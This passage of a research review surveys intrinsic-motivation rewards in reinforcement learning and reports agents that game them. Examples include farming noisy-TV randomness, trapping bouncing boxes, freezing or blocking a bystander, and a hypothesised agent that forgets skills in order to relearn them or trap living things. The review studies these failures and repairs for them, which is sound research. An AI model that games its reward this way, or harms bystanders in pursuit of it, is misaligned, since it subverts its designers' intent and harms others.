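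The IC2 agent gets more reward when its current beliefs about the whole world, including the parts it can't see, match those it has held throughout the episode. Hiding in another room doesn't help, because the agent knows that the particles are still moving and becomes less sure where they are. IC2 went to the particles' room, found them and stopped them, after which it knew where they were without having to look.

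This solution works only if the agent knows that the particles exist, because an agent that had never left the dark room would have no reason to stop them. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to explore and collect data for the model, rewarding it for information gain about the world's rules. This curiosity reward leads the agent to find the moving particles, which it then stops because it is also rewarded for order.

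### Watching, stopping and trapping

Rhinehart and colleagues also tried an agent rewarded for information about the current state of the world. It found the moving particles and watched them without stopping them. In a scene from *Doom*, it turned until a monster was close and then kept the monster in view, as expected, because the monster's random movements kept supplying information and so earned more reward. IC2, by contrast, turned steadily and shot the monsters.

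A third agent was rewarded for both familiar beliefs and information about the current state. In a room with a bouncing box, it often trapped the box near a wall, where the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. It didn't use the action that would have frozen the box. The experimenters suggest that the agent let the box keep moving because the movement gave it more information.

The trapped box comes closest, of all the behaviour in these experiments, to an agent arranging its surroundings so that there is always something left to observe. The agent limited the disturbance but kept it going. The evidence is weak because the explanation is a hypothesis and the experiment used only three training runs for each reward, with results that varied widely for this reward. The result also provides little evidence about learning progress, because the agent could always collect new information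 about where the box was but had nothing new to learn about how boxes bounce.

The same experiments included an agent trained to increase its own empowerment, which it estimated from camera images. In the two worlds with particles or a box, it looked at the moving objects somewhat more often than a random agent did, but it didn't take control of anything. This contrasts with the staircases and bridges, where the agent had a perfect model and could see everything. An incentive to gain control may have little effect when an agent has to learn from images how much control it has.

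Hugessen and colleagues studied an agent that can switch between seeking and avoiding surprise. They placed it in a field of randomly moving butterflies, which it could remove by catching them. A pure surprise minimiser caught the butterflies, because an empty field is predictable. A pure surprise seeker learned to avoid them, which preserved its source of surprise. It therefore had a reason to leave its surroundings as they were and no need to build anything.

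At the start of each episode, the adaptive agent chose between a reward for seeking surprise and a reward for avoiding it. It favoured whichever reward had made the entropy of its experience differ most from a random agent's, whether higher or lower. In a large field, where a random agent catches few butterflies, it settled on avoiding surprise and caught more than half of them. In a small field, where a random agent catches most of them by accident, it settled on seeking surprise and left them alone.

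The adaptive agent is therefore rewarded for making any kind of difference. Whether it clears the field or preserves it depends on how crowded the field is, which a designer might not think to check. At intermediate densities, it kept switching between the two. These worlds are also very simple. The large field is a grid of 32 by 32 cells, and the agent trained in it for ten million steps.

Rhinehart and colleagues warn that if several robots with a reward like IC2's shared a space outside a simulation, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others, because their movements make the world uncertain. They say such an agent might also trap or destroy living things, unless it judged that cooperating with them would reduce its future uncertainty more. Nobody tested either case, but nothing in the reward would make the agent treat an animal differently from the moving particles and monsters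 in the simulations.

### When one agent's options cost another's

Empowerment creates a related problem when several agents share a world, because unpredictable neighbours reduce an agent's control. Belikov notes that an agent's empowerment can stay high if the others behave regularly or submissively. He also expects agents that compete for resources to keep looking for new places to control, or to defend the ones they have. Sometimes each agent can settle in its own niche and ignore the rest.

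Groups of agents don't have to end up in conflict. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the empowerment measure to several agents at once and reports characteristic forms of organisation in a pair joined by a tendon and in a simulated flock. How a group behaves depends heavily on whose empowerment the reward counts.

Some researchers have proposed assistants that maximise a person's empowerment instead of their own. Such an assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants, since having more options helps with almost any goal. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how this affects a bystander whom the assistant isn't trying to help.

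The experiments take place in grids of five by five cells with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears elsewhere once they reach it. An assistant trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how much the user's actions influence the state of the grid three steps later. The reward doesn't include the bystander's influence. The experimenters measure that after training and compare it with the bystander's influence when the assistant acts at random.

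Other assistants, trained to work out the user's goal and help achieve it, served as a comparison. The table shows the share of layouts, out of 100 per row, in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
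| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Rewarding the user's empowerment often harmed the bystander, but once the assistant had more power, this was safer than inferring the user's goal. Only the differences in the lower two rows are too large to be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the 96 per cent arose because the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so an assistant using it gained little from freezing the bystander. Changing this assumption might change the result.

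In the layouts where the harm was worst, one assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back and ended up standing on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another moved boxes away from the sides of the grid to form a narrow passage and then stood in it, though this didn't happen in every training run. The moved boxes would still be there for a newcomer, so both are examples of trained agents shaping their environment.

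In a third layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but left it, because the user never needed that corner. Leaving the bystander trapped counts as a loss only because the comparison is with an assistant that moves boxes at random and sometimes frees the bystander by accident. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, the bystander would probably have lost nothing. The percentages also count any loss, however small, so they don't measure how much influence the bystander lost.

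The paper proves a condition for such losses. Some actions help the user but harm the bystander by at least δ, and η is how much more often the trained assistant takes these actions than the comparison assistant does, with later actions discounted. The bystander must lose overall if η × δ is greater than everything it gains from the assistant's other actions. For example, if each harmful action harms the bystander by 0.5 and the assistant takes four more of them after discounting, the bystander loses at least 2 and is worse off overall if it gains less than 2 elsewhere. An opportunity to harm the bystander isn't enough to guarantee a loss, so two assistants can have very different effects in the same layout.

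One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original reward had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. There is also no agreed way to decide how much weight each person should get. And the assistant would have to know what every bystander can do, which is feasible on a grid with one bystander but much harder in a hospital ward or a busy office.

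## Observed failures of novelty and prediction-error rewards

Researchers have trained far more agents with rewards for prediction error and novelty than for empowerment, mostly in mazes and video games. These agents rarely built anything, and several kept repeating an action whose result they couldn't predict.

### How the two standard rewards work

ICM and RND, the novelty-seeking methods that did badly at *Tetris*, are the baselines in most later work. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues introduced ICM, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). They wanted to reward prediction errors without rewarding an agent for watching leaves move in a breeze, which it can never predict in detail. They divided the causes of change in an agent's view into things the agent controls, things it can't control but that affect it (such as another driver's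 car), and things it neither controls nor is affected by (such as the leaves). Prediction errors about the first two kinds should earn a reward, and errors about the third should not.

ICM learns this filter by guessing actions. One network turns each image s into a short summary, φ(s). Another looks at the summaries of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Moving leaves don't help with the guess, so training gives the network no reason to include them in the summary. A third network predicts the next summary from the current one and the action, and the reward is its error:

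r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the predicted summary, φ(s′) the actual one, and η sets the size of the reward.

RND, or random network distillation, doesn't predict the future at all. A network with fixed random weights turns each image x into a list of numbers, f(x). A second network, f̂, trains on the images the agent has seen and tries to produce the same numbers. The reward is

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

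Random network distillation (RND) rewards an agent for the error a trained network makes when predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network for the same image. The error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as similar ones become common. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little experience of similar cases, randomness in the thing to be predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best available model. Only the first indicates novelty. RND avoids the second and third because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, and the designer can give the trained network the same structure as the fixed one. An agent that has seen many coins land heads and many land tails therefore gets almost no reward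 for watching another toss, even though it can't predict the result.

### A television with a remote control

Earlier that year, much of the same team had trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that agents using ICM's features scored better than random play in about three quarters of the Atari games. The team hadn't noticed randomness trapping an agent in any game, so they built a maze to test for it.

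The maze had nine rooms. The agent started in one, and a goal worth +1 was in the room furthest away. Agents trained only on the goal reward never found the goal, but with a curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time. The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning, whether the agent used ICM's features or those of a random network. Some agents still eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The goal reward may have helped them, since an agent that happens to reach the goal then has another reason to leave the television.

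The remote control makes this the simplest case of an agent producing its own novelty. The agent's action produces the unpredictable picture, and the reward arrives at the next step, so the agent doesn't need a long horizon or a lucky sequence of actions. As with the entropy seeker's eight-colour screen, learning doesn't end the reward. ICM's filter doesn't remove the television, because a change of channel is the best evidence that the agent pressed the button.

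Using the remote changes at most the channel on the television, and the rest of the maze stays the same. The experiment therefore shows agents producing novelty on demand without changing anything important about their environment.

In October 2026, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* analysed a version in which the choice is permanent. A machine has an alarm that may ring once or never. When the agent starts the machine, it can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently switches off a display, or keep the display on and give up the answer. The display responds to button presses with digits and random colours, following a rule the agent already knows. Under both prediction-error rewards in the analysis, every optimal policy skips the inspection, at any discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward for rarely seen observations gives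 the same result over any horizon of at least 64 steps. In each case, the agent keeps the display on for its noise. The proof covers optimal policies and doesn't show what training would produce.

### What agents did without a television

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) incidentally found similar behaviour in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*. They put ICM agents in randomly generated 3D mazes with the simulator's nine standard actions, one of which fires a laser-like gadget. Firing it didn't help the agents find the goal, but they learned to shoot at the walls until they ran out of ammunition. In *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) explain that the result of a shot is predictable in theory but too hard for the agent's model to predict in practice. An ordinary tool can therefore be as rewarding as a noisy television if the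 agent's model is too weak to predict its effects.

When Savinov and colleagues removed the goal reward, the ICM agents scored 72 on a measure of ground covered, compared with 191 for agents with no reward at all. Removing the fire action raised the ICM score only to 87. From videos, the experimenters suspected that the agents, no longer able to seek surprise by firing, were instead getting stuck near walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most.

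The Atari game *Bank Heist* gives the agent more power over its surroundings. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Whenever the car leaves a maze and re-enters, the banks reappear in random places. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that an agent trained only on ICM's reward kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither where the banks would appear nor when the dynamite would explode. Its score rose, since banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. When the experimenters changed the reward to exclude estimated noise, the agent covered more of the maze and scored less. This is good evidence that the reward for unpredictability caused the behaviour.

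In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next image ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The experimenters had made the game randomly repeat some of the agent's actions, so an agent near the boundary couldn't tell which room it would be in next. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward and 8,152 for one with RND. Once an RND agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects, which Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, went in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The experimenters suggest that these situations stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experiences them.

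In two-player *Pong*, Burda and colleagues gave the agents on both sides a prediction-error reward and no reward for winning points. The rallies grew longer until they broke the game's emulator, which began cycling through background colours and stopped responding. The changing colours appeared only because the game had run so long, and nothing suggests that the agents were seeking them. In *Pong* against the computer, the games also got longer while the agent's score levelled off, so the agent was keeping the ball in play instead of trying to win.

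The same reward worked well in *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The remaining bricks form more complicated patterns as the game goes on, and losing the last life restores the original wall, which the agent has seen many times. The experimenters think this is why the agent tried to stay alive.

| Behaviour | Did the agent change its surroundings? |
|---|---|
| Re-entering mazes in *Bank Heist* | Yes, each entry put the banks in new places |
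| Breaking bricks in *Breakout* | Yes, until the wall was restored |
| Shooting at maze walls | Barely; the only evident lasting change was the missing ammunition |
| Long rallies in *Pong* | No, it prolonged an interaction |
| Moving between two rooms | No, it chose a place where its next position was uncertain |
| Playing near skulls and lasers | No, it chose risky places and prolonged the interaction there |

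*Bank Heist* is the strongest case of environment shaping here, though the agent only repeated a move that already triggered a new layout. The *Breakout* case is weaker because any agent that keeps returning the ball will break bricks, even if it gains nothing from the patterns.

*Montezuma's Revenge* also gives some idea of why these agents don't undertake longer projects. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish, the player must save two keys for the last two doors and leave easier doors shut. RND agents rarely discovered this, because the novelty reward for saving keys was too small to outweigh the immediate reward for using them. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND can handle short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not coordinated decisions over long periods. Giving the novelty reward a longer horizon, by raising its discount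 factor from 0.99 to 0.999, made performance worse in agents that also received the game reward. Such an agent would probably also struggle to build something that produced novelty only once it was finished.

### Repairs before 2025

ICM's action-relevant features, an early repair, filter out the leaves but not the television.

RND handles a television with few channels, as it does the coin toss, but fails when the supply of pictures is very large. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added a button to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* that replaced the next frame with an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The rewards from both RND and ICM were vulnerable to these images. The 2022 version of the work, *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues), adds that ensembles, which reward the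 agent where a group of models disagree in their predictions, aren't reliably robust to random observations either.

Savinov and colleagues instead gave the agent a memory of what it had seen during the current episode. A network estimates how many steps separate the current observation from those in memory, and the agent gets a bonus only if the number is large enough. A new channel is one button press away from the old one, so it shouldn't count as novel, and neither should the view after a shot. These agents covered far more of the maze than agents trained with ICM, scoring 475 against 72, and didn't develop the same firing habit. The method discourages quick surprises but still rewards novelty that takes many steps to reach.

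Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried to measure the noise and subtract it. Their model predicts both the next observation and the variance of that observation, which is how widely it expects the result to scatter. For each part of the observation, the reward is

r = (actual value − predicted value)² − η × predicted variance

Suppose η is 1, static gives an average squared error of 4, and the model has learned to predict a variance of 4. The average reward for static is then 0. An unfamiliar door with a squared error of 9 and a predicted variance of 1 gives a reward of 8.

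In small grid worlds, adding an action that filled about half the agent's view with random values made ordinary prediction-error agents visit far fewer places. It barely affected agents whose reward subtracted an estimate of the variance from the prediction error. This correction depends on an accurate variance estimate, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that the estimate may become unreliable in unfamiliar territory, which a curious agent is supposed to explore.

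In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) tried rewarding new kinds of surprise. Their system records how each prediction was wrong, not just by how much, and tries to reconstruct the latest error from earlier ones. The agent gets a reward only to the extent that this reconstruction fails. In their maze test, the agent carried the television and could switch on fresh white noise at any time, so the number of channels was unlimited.

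Adding this surprise memory to RND raised the agent's score by about 25 per cent, to 0.9, only slightly above the 0.85 of an agent with no curiosity. The memory weakened the attraction of noise, but the television still brought in more intrinsic reward than anything else in the maze.

The surprise memory helped more in a grid world with lava, where the full score was about 100. An agent with no curiosity scored 78. Adding RND lowered the score to 25, because lava is unusual and hard to predict, so the agent kept dying near it. Adding the surprise memory to RND raised the score to 71. Le and colleagues also describe curious agents that can be distracted by repeatedly dropping and picking up a key, which changes the world only trivially.

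### The same methods on newer tests

Hou, An and Du (2025) still call exploration in the presence of noisy televisions an open problem in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. They compared older and newer rewards in a version of *Mountain Car*, where a car must rock its way out of a valley. In the noisy version, an extra control freezes the car and replaces the agent's observation with random numbers. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited, averaged over five runs.

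| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (their method) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Time needed to reach an observation from those in memory (EDT) | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
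| Distance between successive states (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Prediction error in ICM's features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

ICM went from one of the best rewards to the worst once the agent could make its own noise. The noise-subtracting method explored little even without the noise button, and less than half as much with it. Learning progress held up best, but its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version was small compared with the variation between runs.

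A simpler test with handwritten digits shows one reason subtracting noise can fail. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The noise-subtracting method took about 400 training steps to stop rewarding either type of transition, compared with about 150 for learning progress. Until then, it gave larger rewards for the random digits, so an agent would have favoured them. EDT, a later relative of the step-counting method, never stopped giving them larger rewards.

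EME was the strongest method in the original *Space Invaders*. When the game was changed so that doing nothing replaced the screen with a random photograph, EME's score fell to zero.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested the older rewards in a grid where half the cells behaved predictably and the other half showed random television pixels. Raw prediction error failed completely. RND failed in much the same way when its input included the pixels, because every visit supplied a new picture. When its input was only the agent's position, the pictures no longer mattered, but the agent still spent a lot of time in the noisy half. A reward that counted visits had a similar weakness. Late in training, it sent the agent to the predictable half only 58.7 per cent of the time, because it rewards rarely visited cells equally whether or not there is anything to learn there.

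### Endless pictures that the agent can learn

These repairs mostly try to stop an agent from earning reward for noise. But the television could instead show a different short animation after each press, with a ball that follows a new rule the agent could learn. It would then do the same thing as the pattern generator, except that the agent would not have to build it.

| Repair | What it would do with the new animations |
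|---|---|
| ICM's action-relevant features | Keep rewarding them, because the agent's button press causes them |
| RND | Keep rewarding them until its network can handle any animation of this type |
| Memory of steps between observations | Withhold the reward if it correctly judges that each picture is only a few steps away |
| Subtracting estimated noise | Reward the errors that more practice could remove |
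| Surprise memory | Reward errors that don't resemble earlier ones |
| Learning progress | Reward the agent for learning each new rule |

The entries follow from how each reward works. The experiments described here used static, random numbers, or images in random order, so they don't show whether an agent would stay at such a screen. Step-counting is most likely to prevent this, but it would still reward the agent if starting each new animation took long enough. The other repairs make noise less attractive and leave learnable novelty as the better source of reward, which is what designers usually want. They don't distinguish learnable things that were already in the world from those the agent produced.

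Designers can also limit the reward regardless of where the novelty comes from. *CDE* (2025), a method for training language models, gives a bonus for answers that the model was unlikely to give, but caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward. Without a cap, the model might learn to write strange, poor answers that earn the bonus. The cap reduces this incentive but does not remove it.

Another option is to multiply the intrinsic reward by a factor that shrinks during training. This may be needed because, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, a curiosity reward that noise keeps from fading can pull the final policy away from the best way to do the task. If the factor falls to zero, the agent eventually has no incentive to produce learnable animations or static. But it also has no reward left for exploring, so this repair, like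 the fixed test set, doesn't suit open-ended learning.

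## Experiments with learning-progress and competence-progress rewards

Learning progress was the most robust reward when Hou and colleagues let agents make their own noise, but it is harder to measure than prediction error. The test described earlier scores the agent's prediction of the same event before and after its model updates. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that this doesn't work for an agent that memorises single examples. Such an agent would predict a frame of static perfectly the second time, so even noise would look like progress. Chance can also hide real learning when the test uses only one event.

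Their robots compare average errors from two periods instead:

r = mean earlier error − mean recent error

They typically averaged about 25 errors and compared that average with the one from 15 predictions earlier. The table uses four errors per period to keep the sums short.

| Activity | Earlier errors | Recent errors | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static | 9, 3, 6, 6 (mean 6) | 5, 8, 7, 3 (mean 5.75) | 0.25 |
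| Flipping a familiar lamp switch | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 (mean 0.1) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 (mean 0.1) | 0 |
| Rolling a ball down a new ramp | 8, 7, 6, 7 (mean 7) | 5, 4, 3, 4 (mean 4) | 3 |

A prediction-error reward would now be higher for the static (5.75) than for the ramp (4), while a learning-progress reward would be higher for the ramp. The static's learning progress is slightly above zero by chance, and could be slightly below zero with different random values.

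Longer averages reduce the effect of this luck but react more slowly. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, discuss the same problem for success rates. The difference between two measurements is mostly noise if they are too close together in time, and misses recent changes if they are too far apart. They therefore keep a fast-moving and a slow-moving average for each task and use the difference between the two.

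### False progress

If the robot stops watching static and turns to the lamp, its average error falls from about 6 to 0.1. A measure that ignores the change of activity gives it a reward of 5.9, almost twice what it gets for actually learning about the ramp. The same thing happened with the leaf and the white wall. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that a robot may then concentrate on switching between activities instead of practising any of them. Going back to the static subtracts the same 5.9, but if the designer counts only falls in error, the robot can keep earning reward by switching back and forth.

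An agent that can alter its surroundings could also get this reward by switching off a noisy machine, because its errors would fall even though it had learned nothing.

The 2007 robots avoid this by grouping similar situations. They start with one region that covers every combination of sensor readings and actions. When a region holds too many examples, the robot splits it in two, choosing the split that makes outcomes within each part most alike. Each region has its own predictor and record of errors, so the robot doesn't compare its errors on static with its errors on the lamp. False progress can return if a region still mixes quiet and noisy situations.

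The sorting also affects whether a learning-progress reward gives the robot a reason to build something new. Suppose the robot has mastered its ramp and builds another. If the new ramp falls in the same region, the average error there jumps, and the robot loses as much reward as it later gains by learning the new paths. Compression progress has no such penalty for new data. If the new ramp gets its own region with no history, the robot gains the reward without the loss. In the 2007 system, a new region inherits the errors of the region it came from, so the robot would still lose at least some reward.

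Hou and colleagues compare old and new prediction errors for the same observation and action, without using regions. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the estimated old error minus the actual new one, both on a logarithmic scale. Under simplified assumptions about noise, they prove that this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. If the reward used the error of one particular old model instead, it could be negative even when the model had learned something.

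### Robots that choose what to learn

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried their method on a simulated two-wheeled robot whose sounds controlled a toy. One range of sounds made the toy move at random, and another made it jump to the robot. A third stopped the toy, so its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. The robot made all kinds of sounds for about 250 steps, then concentrated on making the toy jump, which was easy to predict, and later on stopping it, which was harder. It rarely made the sounds that led to random movement. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the harder relationship about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

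They then put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, bite and bash, but it couldn't walk. Its sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it.

In the run described in detail, the robot began with random actions and then spent a while just looking around. Next it bit in all directions, then bashed in all directions, and then looked closely around one of the toys. After that, it repeatedly bit the toy it could bite and, finally, bashed the toy it could bash. Nobody had programmed this order or rewarded successful bites. In 200 simulated runs, every robot had a period of frequent successful biting, and 78 per cent had a period of successful bashing. Only 34 per cent went through the full sequence, from looking around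 to badly aimed and then well-aimed actions.

The play-mat experiment couldn't have produced a robot that builds, because it lacked two of the conditions that make building worthwhile. The robot waited about a second after each action, so the toys were back at rest before it acted again. It also considered only its next reward. Oudeyer and colleagues deliberately chose an environment with "no memory", since lasting effects would have delayed some rewards and required more complicated learning methods.

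### Choosing goals by competence

Other agents measure progress in what they can do. In *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018), a simulated robot arm faces two cubes on a table and chooses among four types of goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube, placing a cube and stacking one cube on the other. It uses a tenth of its attempts to test itself. Its progress on a type of goal is its success rate over the latest batch of tests minus its rate over the previous batch.

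The arm picks goal type i with probability

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |progress(i)| / sum of |progress| over all types

where N is the number of types and ε is the share of choices made at random. Suppose ε is 0.4 and the success rates for the four types have changed by +30, 0, −10 and 0 percentage points. The arm then picks the first type 55 per cent of the time, the third 25 per cent and each of the others 10 per cent. The third type gets extra practice because the formula ignores the minus sign.

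Colas and colleagues use the absolute value of progress because a neural network can lose one skill while it practises others. In one run, the arm became worse at placing cubes after about 80,000 attempts, and the formula directed more practice to that skill. To test this, they shifted the arm's perception of one cube partway through training. Arms that chose goals by absolute progress regained 95 per cent of their earlier performance after 43,000 attempts, compared with 78,000 for arms that chose at random. Their advantage over random choice also grew as they were given more impossible goals, such as pushing a cube that was out of reach.

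Kanitscheider and colleagues trained *Minecraft* agents to fetch any of 107 items on request, from dirt to diamonds. They compared absolute progress, which counts declines as well as gains, with a measure that counts only gains. With either measure, agents learned about 80 items at best, where learning an item meant succeeding in more than 5 per cent of attempts. But agents trained with the gains-only measure repeatedly forgot many of their items and then relearned them. When the agent improved at finding saplings, it got more sapling tasks, spent more time on the surface and improved at other surface items too. Meanwhile it forgot how to mine, and the gains-only measure didn't count the decline. Its performance on underground items recovered after another 1,000 to 2,000 training updates. With absolute progress, the agent got mining tasks again as soon as its mining declined, and the cycles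 didn't occur.

The experimenters ran each version once because each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, though they report little variation between runs. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) had also found that absolute values improved almost every algorithm it tested.

### Does absolute progress pay an agent to forget?

Suppose an agent's success rate at a task rises from 0 to 80 per cent, drops to 30 and returns to 80. If the designer paid the agent directly for progress, the reward in percentage points would be:

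| What counts as progress | First learning | Lapse and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Gains minus losses | 80 | 0 |
| Gains only | 80 | 50 |
| Absolute change | 80 | 100 |

An agent rewarded for the absolute change in its performance would have an incentive to forget what it had learned. It would get more reward from forgetting and relearning the task once than from learning it the first time, and it could repeat the cycle indefinitely.

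An agent rewarded for absolute progress could also change its environment to make itself lose a skill. Colas and colleagues mention an icy floor as a possible cause of such a loss. The agent would gain reward by icing its own floor and learning to walk again, and once it could walk well on ice, it could look for another disruption.

The systems described here don't reward the acting policy for progress. In CURIOUS, the policy receives a reward of 0 when it reaches its goal and −1 when it doesn't, so failing on purpose would lower its reward. Progress only determines which goal comes next, and the rule that picks goals uses recent progress and doesn't plan ahead. A rule that did plan ahead could neglect a skill until the agent got worse at it, then schedule it again so that relearning it would count as progress.

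None of these studies reports an agent that forgot something in order to relearn it. The *Minecraft* cycles come closest, because the gains-only measure counted each rediscovery as new progress. But the cycles arose because practice on the surface crowded out mining, and nothing had trained the task picker to maximise total progress. Absolute progress would reward a planning agent most for lapses, yet it prevented them here because it was used only to choose what to practise.

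The *Minecraft* agent did have another reward that could favour staying incompetent. It received a bonus for collecting items that it supplied on fewer than 10 per cent of requests, even when its current task was to fetch something else. The bonus for an item ended once the agent passed 10 per cent and returned if it fell back. An agent that planned across its own training could therefore keep the bonus by collecting an item during other tasks but failing to supply it on request. The experimenters don't report this behaviour, though they did block a simpler trick by giving no bonus for dropping an item and picking it up again.

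### Agents that seek out or arrange interesting situations

An agent may not need to make new things if it can return to a place that supplies them. In *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022), an agent moved around a grid that never reset. Each time it visited the central square, it got a new target to find. After 5,000 steps, it had learned to value the central square highly and the targets very little. The agent could only move, so it could not build another such square, and its designers had chosen in advance which square would make it curious.

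The clearest case of a curious agent rearranging objects is in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018). The agent moves around a simulated room ten metres square and can push or twist any object in view within two metres. One network takes images from before and after an action and predicts the action. Another predicts how large the first network's errors will be over the coming steps, and the agent favours actions that should lead to large errors.

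With one object in the room, the agent first learned how its own movements changed its view. It then shifted its attention to the object, which was in view and within reach in about 60 per cent of frames, compared with less than 1 per cent for an agent that acted at random. With two objects, an agent that looked 40 steps ahead later brought them together and played with both at once. An agent that looked only 5 steps ahead did not, and neither did one that looked 40 steps ahead but used features like ICM's.

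Gathering the objects is environment shaping, and the comparisons show that it depended on the reward and the horizon. But the agent was rewarded for prediction error, and some of these errors can never shrink. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, nothing moves, so the images don't show how hard it pressed. The agent might have gathered objects partly because pairs produced more such errors.

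The agent probably also learned something from pairs of objects. When the experimenters used its visual features to tell 16 shapes apart, accuracy was 39.7 per cent after training with two objects and 28.5 per cent after training with one. For a random agent, the second object raised accuracy only from 12.3 to 16.1 per cent. Haber and colleagues left building structures to future work and suggested adding learning progress to the reward.

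### Language-model agents

*MAGELLAN* uses a small language model to estimate how its success rate is changing on 25,000 written goals, 80 per cent of which are impossible. The goals involve picking things up and growing plants and animals in a text world. MAGELLAN was the only method without human-made goal categories to reach 90 per cent success on every kind of goal, though a method with them learned faster.

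The estimates also carried over to goals the agent had never practised. They were off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. An agent would need such forecasts to judge whether making a new challenge was worth the effort. In this study, however, the experimenters supplied all the goals and replaced the old set themselves to test the agent on new ones.

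Language-model agents did much more building in an experiment that had no learning reward. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate simulated islands for 30 hours. Each island had twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents' written instructions described them as curious and easily bored but set no task. The agents stacked towers, laid out patterns and invented sports. Almost all discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. One agent drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, after checking its notes for shapes it had already made.

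That agent was giving itself new projects, but not because of a learning-progress reward, since the experiment had none. The instructions or the model's earlier training may explain it. The experimenters also reset each island every hour, so only the agents' notes survived. Those notes helped when Cloos and colleagues later asked for as many five-block towers as possible. Of the 13 experienced agents, 8 built more than two, compared with 2 of 13 newcomers. Erasing every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes reduced the number of towers it typically built from six to two.

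### How long a change could last

| Study | What curiosity or progress controlled | How long a change to the world could last |
|---|---|---|
| Oudeyer and colleagues, play mat | The next action | Until the toys came to rest, before the next action |
| Colas and colleagues | The next goal | One attempt |
| *MAGELLAN* | The next goal | One attempt |
| Hou and colleagues | The reward for each action | One attempt or game |
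| Ady and colleagues | Movement towards targets | The agent couldn't change anything |
| Kanitscheider and colleagues | The next task | Up to 30 minutes, across several tasks |
| Haber and colleagues | Each action, through prediction error | About 8,000 to 33,000 steps |
| Cloos and colleagues | Nothing; the agents had written instructions | One hour |

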